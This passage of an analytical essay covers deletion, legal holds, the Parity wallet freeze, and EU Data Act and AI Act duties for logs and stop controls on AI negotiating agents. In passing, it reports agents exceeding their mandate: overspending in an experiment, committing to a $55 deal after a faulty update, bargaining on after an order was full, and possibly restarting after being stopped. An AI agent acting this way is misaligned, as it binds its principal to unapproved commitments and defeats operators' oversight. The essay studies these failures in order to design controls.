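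Suppliers' confidential information is harder to deal with, because it belongs partly to them. B may have sent drawings or a breakdown of its costs. The manufacturer should erase these once it no longer needs them for the purpose B intended, and sooner if it promised to. It should keep B's prices, because they help explain the deal with A, but store them where an auditor can read them and the next agent can't. When the buyer approved $48 at 10:49, B was asking $49.50. B came down to $47 only after A had accepted. Without those two prices and their times, an auditor might conclude that the buyer had overpaid.

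The transaction record covers the mandate, the offers, the approval and the acceptance. The manufacturer should keep it until nobody can bring a claim about the deal. Under the UN sales convention, a buyer may have up to two years after delivery to report a hidden defect, and in England a party generally has six years to sue for breach of contract. The manufacturer should also set a date for deleting the record, because otherwise it will keep every price limit it ever set.

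For the manufacturer, the rules work out as follows:

| Material | Friday at 17:00 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Revoke them all, then destroy the agent's copies | Keep the public keys as long as the transaction record |
| Working memory | Lock a copy, because the agent kept bargaining with C after the order was full | Erase it once someone has found the fault |
| B's and C's documents | Keep B's, because the buyer can still accept B's offer until 18:00 | Erase both suppliers' documents when A's parts have passed inspection |
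| Transaction record | Hand it to the buyer, with a copy outside the purchasing department | Erase it when the last period for claims has ended |

Erasing every copy is difficult because copies may remain in backups, with the software supplier and with the company that hosts the language model. A common technique is to encrypt the data from each negotiation with its own key. Destroying the key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, including those in old backups. Readable copies at other companies remain, so the manufacturer's contracts with them have to set a deletion date.

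### Legal holds

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation. It overrides a firm's normal deletion schedule. The EU's data protection regulation allows this because its right to erasure does not cover data that a firm needs for legal claims.

On 26 January 2024, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission updated the wording of their document demands to cover messages that delete themselves, according to Covington's *Antitrust Agencies Clarify Their Position on Companies' Preservation Obligations* (2024). The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Justice Department and the FTC Update Guidance that Reinforces Parties' Preservation Obligations*, names Slack, Microsoft Teams and Signal as examples of tools that allow such messages. The agencies presented the update as applying an existing duty to new software,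 and warned that a company that fails to produce these messages may face obstruction of justice charges.

The agencies' announcement concerns companies already involved in an investigation or a lawsuit. It does not ban automatic deletion at other times or mention negotiating agents. But an agent's offers are business communications, just as a buyer's chat messages are, and a firm would be unwise to assume that a court will treat them differently.

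A firm that orders people to keep their messages also needs to check that they do. In a 2023 ruling in the antitrust litigation over Google's app store, quoted by JD Supra, a federal court criticised the company because it "did nothing in the way of auditing or monitoring Chat preservation". Similarly, a firm that puts its agents' records on hold should check a few days later that the records are still there.

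An agent can't tell on its own whether a hold exists. If A's lawyers write to the manufacturer's legal department on Thursday, and the agent is due to erase its memory on Friday at 17:00, the purchasing department may not hear about the letter until Monday. The deletion software should therefore check a list of holds that the legal department maintains, and erase nothing if it can't reach the list. An agent that loses contact with its operator should stop deleting for the same reason it should stop buying.

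### The Parity wallet failure

A deletion can also destroy something that other people depend on. Parity Technologies offered free wallets for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The wallets were smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain and carry out transactions automatically, and they released money only when several people had signed.

Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* explains how owners of Parity wallets lost access to their ether. Every wallet created after 20 July 2017 was a small program that relied on a single shared program, the library, for basic functions such as sending ether. Parity put the library on the blockchain but never ran the step that would have given it an owner. On 6 November an outsider ran that step, became the owner and triggered the library's self-destruct function. The ether was still there, but the wallets had lost the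 code they needed to move it, and their owners could not connect them to a replacement.

The failure froze 513,774.16 ether in 587 wallets, according to Finance Magnates. Proskauer valued the ether at more than $150 million at the time. Hacking Distributed's *Parity Proposals' Potential Problems* (2017) gives 514,774 ether, which is 1,000 more and looks like a mistake. Its estimate of $242 million, five weeks later, is higher mostly because the price of ether had risen.

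A user had pointed out the missing step in August and recommended running it, but Parity decided to include the change in a later update. Parity later acknowledged that the freeze could not have happened without the library's self-destruct function. The function was a leftover that served no purpose in the library, which hundreds of wallets shared.

The only full remedy was to change the blockchain's rules to allow the library to be restored, which needed broad agreement among Ethereum's users. Parity proposed several ways to revive deleted contracts, but Hacking Distributed warned that reviving them carried its own security risks. The users never agreed, and the money stayed frozen.

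Ethereum has since restricted the self-destruct function. *EIP-6780* (Ballet, Buterin and Feist, 2023) proposed that it should still send a contract's ether to a chosen address, but delete the contract's code and data only if called in the same transaction that created the contract. The change took effect with the Dencun upgrade of March 2024 (rya-sge, 2024, *EIP-6780, selfdestruct, we won't miss you*). The stated motive was technical: a planned way of storing accounts would make it impractical to find and delete all of a contract's data. Even so, the change would have prevented the Parity freeze, because the library was more than three months old when the outsider tried to destroy it.

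A contract can still destroy its own ether through the function in one case, when it self-destructs in the transaction that created it. *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026), a proposal under review, would delete the code in that case but keep the balance. Ethereum's developers have thus been moving towards the sensible general rule that deleting a program should not delete what it holds for others.

### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

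The EU's Data Act applies a similar idea to smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. Under Article 36, which has applied since September 2025 and is reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, vendors must provide a way to stop the contract's transactions and to reset or interrupt the program. If a contract has to end, it must be possible to archive its transaction data, logic and code so that others can check what it did. Vendors must also control access strictly, assess their own compliance and issue a formal declaration.

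The article doesn't apply to the purchase of 1,000 parts, or to software that a firm develops only for its own use. It would apply if the manufacturer agreed to share data from its machines with A, and a vendor's program released the data automatically. Even then, the vendor would only have to make an archive possible. The article doesn't require anyone to create one, and it sets no minimum time for keeping it.

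Blockchain companies objected before the law was final. Polygon Labs' *An Open Letter to Representatives of the European Parliament* (2023) challenged the duty to provide a safe stop. In a June 2023 letter published by Stellar (2023), a group of blockchain organisations warned that a large share of existing contracts on public blockchains such as Ethereum could breach the law. The main difficulty, as Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act* (2023) explains, is that a fully decentralised system has nobody in charge who could trigger the stop. The organisations wanted the rule limited to private systems, but the text CoinDesk (2023) obtained in July still covered smart contracts in general.

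Damian Boeselager, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, replied that a smart contract that can't be stopped is the wrong tool for sharing data (DL News). His answer is fair for two companies that can choose their software. Osborne Clarke also doubted that many commercial blockchain systems are truly decentralised.

Another objection concerned who may press the switch. Kitco's *EU Parliament approves the Data Act* (2023) reports that the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel asked whether it would be the contract's creator, public authorities or the courts. The final law addresses this only in its introductory notes, which state that stopping a contract implies the consent of both parties. If that meant consent at the time of stopping, one party could keep a faulty program running by refusing. The parties should agree beforehand that either can stop it alone.

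The Parity case supports the industry's worry that attackers could target a stop function. But Article 36 requires a function that stops the contract, whereas Parity's function deleted the library. If an outsider had only been able to pause the library, they might have been persuaded to resume it.

### The proposal to delete the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 29 May, keeps the deletion and gives three reasons: there are no agreed standards, terms such as "robustness" are not clearly defined, and the duty to provide a safe stop may be incompatible with blockchains that nobody can alter. Taylor Wessing adds that few firms use smart contracts to share data, and most of those uses are experimental.

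Brando Benifei, who drafted the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), wants to keep the article. He accepts that it is unclear and burdensome, but argues that deleting it would remove minimum safeguards for control and auditing.

Benifei has the better argument on records. A blockchain that nobody can alter may be hard to stop, but it is very easy to archive, so the industry's main objection is no reason to drop the archive requirement. The lack of standards is a reason to write them, not to drop the requirement. In practice, dropping it would change little for now, because so few firms use smart contracts.

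Article 36 remains in force. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, but that Parliament did not yet have one. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February, and the two sides can start negotiating only after that.

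### An agent told to erase everything

If the manufacturer had told its agent to erase everything as soon as a deal closed, the agent would have deleted the mandate, the messages and the log at 11:31 on Friday.

A court could still establish the basic bargain, because A has the offer of 1,000 units at $48 and its own acceptance. The court could also ask B and C for their messages. It could not recover the $50 limit, the buyer's approval or the failed request for C's price, because no supplier ever had them. If A's agent had also erased everything, the court might have only a delivery note and a record of a $48,000 payment. It could work out the price per unit from these, but not the promised delivery date or the warranty.

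Erasing records would often hurt the manufacturer. In the dispute over the $55 deal, it needed to prove that it had set a limit of $50. Even if A held a hash of the settings from Monday, the hash would prove nothing once the manufacturer had erased the settings. The software supplier, whose faulty update disabled the price check, would benefit. A buyer should therefore be wary of a product that erases its records by default.

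Erasure also helps parties that have conspired. If the suppliers' agents had agreed with each other not to go below $47, the only direct evidence would be in the suppliers' records, which the manufacturer would never have seen. Antitrust agencies demand the contents of disappearing messages with such cases in mind.

In US federal courts, if a party should have kept data for a lawsuit and erased it to deprive the other side of it, the judge may presume that the data was unfavourable. Intent is harder to prove when the instruction to erase dates from long before the dispute, so a party that wants to hide evidence has a reason to set a standing instruction.

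An agent that negotiates the sale of a $20 lamp on a second-hand marketplace can reasonably erase nearly everything when it ends. The seller needs a receipt until the buyer can no longer complain, but the agent can immediately delete the conversation about why the seller is moving house.

### Conditions for safe deletion

An operator can let an agent's data disappear safely if four conditions hold:

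- The firm has settled every obligation that depends on the data, or a named person has taken it over.
- The records that others may need are outside the agent, and someone has checked that the copy is complete, for example against the latest hash in the chain.
- Separate software has confirmed that the deletion has proper authority and that no legal hold applies.
- The log shows what kinds of data the operator erased, when, under which rule and on whose authority, without repeating the data.

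Parity's library met the last condition, since the blockchain publicly recorded its destruction, but the record did not help the owners of 587 wallets that still depended on it. The check on authority failed because the software confirmed only that the person giving the command owned the library, and he had made himself the owner shortly before. The authority to delete should therefore come from a list that the operator draws up in advance, and changing the list should require a second person's approval.

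The agent should not do the erasing itself, because if a program fails halfway through deleting its own files, nothing may be left running to report the failure or finish the job. The manufacturer's agent can request deletion at 17:00, and separate software can then delete each kind of material once its conditions are met, which on Friday evening is true only of the credentials.

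## Who must provide logs and stop controls

Almost everything the manufacturer has done to supervise its agent has been voluntary. No law required its purchasing department to build a hash chain or practise using a kill switch. But regulators do require trading firms to have limits and ways to cancel their orders. Whether firms that use negotiating agents should face a similar duty is debatable.

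### The argument for a duty

The case for a duty runs as follows:

1. An agent's deals bind its principal.
2. Agents sometimes exceed their mandate.
3. The losses grow until somebody intervenes.
4. Only some parties can build the controls that make intervention possible.
5. Those parties should therefore have to build them.

An agent's deals generally bind its principal. Under rules like UNCITRAL's, the $55 deal with supplier A probably stands even though nobody approved it. When a deal does not bind the principal, as can happen with consumers, the trader bears the loss instead.

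How often an agent exceeds its mandate depends on the software around it. The agents that overspent in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues were restrained only by an instruction. A working price check would have blocked the offers that were too high, but it does not catch a promise in a chat message, such as the one to C. An agent that only advises a human can't commit its principal, so the duty to provide logs and stop controls should cover only agents that can make commitments.

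Losses grow with time only when an agent keeps making commitments. The faulty workshop agent committed another $10,000 every minute, so a kill switch would have saved a lot of money. The $55 deal cost the manufacturer $5,000 more than its limit as soon as A received the acceptance, and stopping the agent a minute later would not have reduced that loss. For an agent that makes one large purchase, limits and prior approval help more than a fast kill switch.

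Not every party can build the controls. A manufacturer that runs its own agent can put a checkpoint between the agent and its suppliers, but a private seller on Xianyu can't, because Alibaba runs the agent there.

### Do firms already protect themselves?

Even if all this is true, a legal duty needs a further justification. A firm that overpays for parts bears the loss itself, and the law does not usually require firms to protect their own money. Large buyers also get controls without a law, so a legal duty might add little except paperwork. Pactum's clients, for example, set thresholds and can follow negotiations on a dashboard.

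This objection is stronger for kill switches than for logs. A kill switch mainly protects the principal, so the principal has good reason to want one. A log also protects supplier A, which could use it as evidence against the manufacturer, so a firm that expects disputes may prefer to log little or nothing.

Self-interest also works badly when the party that controls the software does not pay for its mistakes. The faulty update that led to the $55 deal cost the software company nothing at the time. The manufacturer could have chosen a more careful company, but a buyer can't easily tell from a sales demonstration whether an agent will restart itself after someone stops it.

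Knight Capital had every reason to protect itself but failed to. It was also subject to a binding rule, but five months before the failure its chief executive certified only that the firm had processes for complying, not that its controls complied. The case is therefore evidence against relying on self-interest, and equally against relying on a legal duty that nobody checks in practice.

### The burden on small suppliers

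The other main objection is cost. Suppose a software supplier spends $60,000 a year on building and maintaining logs and stop controls. That is $60 per client if it has 1,000 clients, but $5,000 per client if it has 12. If the controls prevent an average of $1,000 in losses per client each year, they are worth the money only in the first case.

A supplier's size is a poor guide to the damage its product can do. Twelve clients whose agents each commit $10,000 a minute could lose far more than 1,000 people using agents to sell old lamps. The duty to provide logs and stop controls should therefore grow with the amount of money the agents can commit, and a small supplier could reduce its burden by capping that amount.

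A setting that blocks every offer at the checkpoint is cheap to build. Certificates, risk assessments and technical files cost much more, so a legislator who wants to help small firms can start by cutting those requirements.

### What each party can see and stop

The duty to provide logs and stop controls could fall on any of the principal, the operator, the software supplier and the marketplace. One firm may fill several of these roles, but the table lists them separately.

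| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Finished deals, invoices and deliveries | Its own payments | Offers that are still open |
| Operator | Live messages, the budget ledger and approvals | All the agent's offers and acceptances | Faults that other firms have already found |
| Software supplier | Its own code, and faults that affect many clients | Every copy that it hosts | Whether an order is already full |
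| Marketplace | Both sides' messages on its own site | Any agent's offers on that site | The mandate, and deals on other sites |

The duty to watch the agent and stop it fits the operator best. At 13:55 on Friday, the software supplier would have seen an ordinary conversation with C. Only the manufacturer's purchasing department, as operator, could see that the order was full and act within minutes.

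An operator can use only the controls that come with its software, so the software supplier should have to build them. The operator needs a log it can copy and a stop control it can use without the supplier's help. The supplier should also have to warn every operator when it discovers a fault, because one operator can't know what went wrong at another.

A supplier that hosts its clients' agents could stop them all at once. That would be useful after a faulty update, but an attacker or a careless employee could halt hundreds of firms' purchasing in the same way. The supplier should use this power only for faults that affect many clients, and tell those clients immediately so they can finish urgent purchases by hand.

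The principal has to set the mandate, because only the principal knows what it wants to buy and at what price. It should also name the person who takes over after a stop. If someone else operates the agent, the principal needs a contractual right to have that operator stop it.

A marketplace should carry most of the duty to provide logs and stop controls when its users are private individuals, because they can't inspect its software or run their own checkpoint. However, a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale loses money when it stops a deal, so it should have to block an agent whenever the agent's user asks. A marketplace also can't catch every problem. If an agent buys the same printer on three sites, each site records one normal purchase.

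### Logs and stop controls under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general legal duty to provide logs and stop controls, but these rules cover only "high-risk" AI systems, a category that excludes most purchasing agents. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. These are roughly the software supplier and the operator.

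Suppose the manufacturer uses an agent to negotiate pay with 40 seasonal workers. An agent of this kind would normally count as high-risk.

The rule on logs, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. It doesn't require a pay agent's log to include each offer, the mandate's version or a manager's approval. In practice, nobody could check whether the agent was paying people unfairly without seeing the offers. The article also doesn't mention hash chains or outside copies.

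The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the rule on human oversight. A provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves oddly;
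- remain aware of automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act does not define a safe state. If the pay agent has nine offers open when the manager stops it, halting the program is not enough, because the nine people may still accept. A sensible reading would require someone to take over those offers. The manager may also be unable to "reverse" an offer that a worker has accepted, since the worker could hold the employer to it.

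Article 14 doesn't require a human to approve each offer. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification. The employer might therefore comply with Article 14 while letting the agent agree on wages by itself, although EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

Article 14 requires a way to stop the system. Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, sets out the deployer's duties. As deployer, the manufacturer would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system. If it had reason to think the agent endangered people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to suspend use of the agent and inform the provider and the authorities.

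Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's. The logs of an agent that negotiates pay should be kept considerably longer than six months, because a worker might learn two years later that colleagues were offered more for the same job.

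The words "under their control" can also leave a gap. If the software supplier hosts the log and deletes it after six months, the manufacturer may never have had a log under its control to keep. The manufacturer should arrange to receive its own copy.

### Which negotiating agents are high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, or a safety component of one. Or it may have one of the purposes listed in Annex III, which include employment decisions and credit scoring, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Buying parts from companies is not on the list, and an agent that overspends a purchasing budget does not threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which the rules exist to protect.

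The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples of systems on both sides of the line. Applied to negotiating agents, they suggest the following results:

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 parts from A, B and C | No | The sellers are companies, and the agent is buying goods |
| Sets or negotiates workers' pay | Yes | It decides the terms of a working relationship |
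| Shortlists freelance designers and bargains over their fees | Probably | It affects which individuals get work |
| Assesses a consumer's creditworthiness and negotiates a loan | Yes | It assesses an individual's credit |
| Checks a company's finances and negotiates payment terms | No | The credit rule protects individuals |
| Suggests cheap flights and hotels for staff | No | It does not affect anyone's career or pay |

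The hardest cases involve one-person businesses. The Commission treats a platform's ranking of self-employed service providers as high-risk because it affects their future work and livelihoods. If supplier C were a self-employed machinist, the same reasoning might apply to an agent that regularly chose which machinist got the manufacturer's custom work. A single order for standard parts looks much more like an ordinary purchase.

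Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk rules because they don't materially influence a decision. An agent that only arranges times for pay talks would probably qualify for this exemption, but one that chooses the offers would not. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals. A pay agent that adjusted its offers to each worker's past behaviour would probably be profiling them.

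The Act also covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, so it may not cover a simple scripted bot, even though a mistyped threshold in such a bot could underpay all 40 workers just as easily.

The software supplier can't always avoid the high-risk category by excluding pay talks in its terms of service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the purpose for which the supplier presents the product. If a supplier advertised an agent that could "negotiate anything" and did not consistently exclude pay talks, the product could count as high-risk. An exclusion in the small print would not help if its advertisements showed the agent negotiating salaries. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

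A client can also take on the supplier's duties by changing what the product is for. If the manufacturer bought an ordinary purchasing agent and used it to negotiate with its seasonal workers, Article 25 would treat the manufacturer as the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for designing the log and the stop control. The original supplier would have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

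### A delay until 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems, including those for pay and credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026 the EU amended the Act, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

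- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose under Annex III; and
- 2 August 2028 for safety components and regulated products under Annex I.

The amendment attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected. These are good reasons to postpone formal product assessments but weaker reasons to postpone a stop button, because a competent supplier can build one without waiting for a standard.

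The Act will generally apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. A supplier could launch a pay agent in November 2027 and keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Few suppliers of language-model agents will leave a product unchanged for long, but they may dispute which changes are significant. Given the provision's purpose, I think replacing the underlying model should count, because the new model may make different offers from the same instructions.

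Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendment also lets smaller firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation and keep their quality management proportionate to their size. National authorities must consider these firms' economic viability when setting penalties. The amendment did not change Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26, so small suppliers must still build the log and the stop control. It is right to relax the paperwork rather than the controls, since the controls protect people more directly.

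### Guidance and model rules

Outside the high-risk category, most of the relevant texts are voluntary. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* address people who shop through software, a group that the AI Act's high-risk rules mostly leave out. The model rules include detailed design requirements for digital assistants and rules for supplying them. They place obligations on businesses according to their size, and have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them.

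They also cover the supplier's liability to third parties. Liability can encourage good design even where no rule prescribes a particular control. A supplier that might have to compensate a shop for ten unwanted printers has a financial reason to make its assistant ask before ordering more than one. Scaling the duties to the supplier's size makes them affordable for small suppliers, but their assistants can cause the same losses as a large supplier's.

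Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends limiting what an agent can do and deciding in advance which actions need human approval. In the United States, NIST, the standards institute, has a voluntary AI risk management framework which recommends that organisations assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating a system that does not perform as intended. That would cover the manufacturer's agent, but the organisation would have to decide for itself what should happen to the agent's open offers.

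The World Health Organization (WHO) appears to go further for contract negotiations. *External facing* (Pujari, 2026) describes a procurement use case on the organisation's AI portal. The entry says that AI can streamline purchasing but that contract negotiations often require human judgement. It lists managing vendors under both "Allowed" and "Not Allowed", and mentions negotiating contracts without human oversight only in its explanation. This most likely means that AI may help manage vendors but must not negotiate contracts unsupervised.

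Such a rule makes sense for an organisation that buys medical supplies, where poor delivery terms can matter more than a high price. But the entry does not define oversight, so a person who approves every contract and a person who glances at a dashboard once a day could both claim to provide it. WHO guidance also does not bind the manufacturer or its suppliers.

### What the manufacturer can ask for

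The AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover the manufacturer's purchase of parts, so the manufacturer has to secure logs and stop controls through its contract with the software company. The contract should give the manufacturer a full copy of the log, which it can keep until the last period for claims ends. The contract should also let the purchasing department stop the agent at any hour without contacting the software company. Finally, it should require the software company to give notice before replacing the language model and to pay for losses if one of its updates disables the price check.

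A large manufacturer can probably get most of these terms. A five-person workshop that buys the same product online has to accept the standard contract, and often can't find out how the stop control works until it needs to use it. Small buyers would benefit most from a legal minimum.
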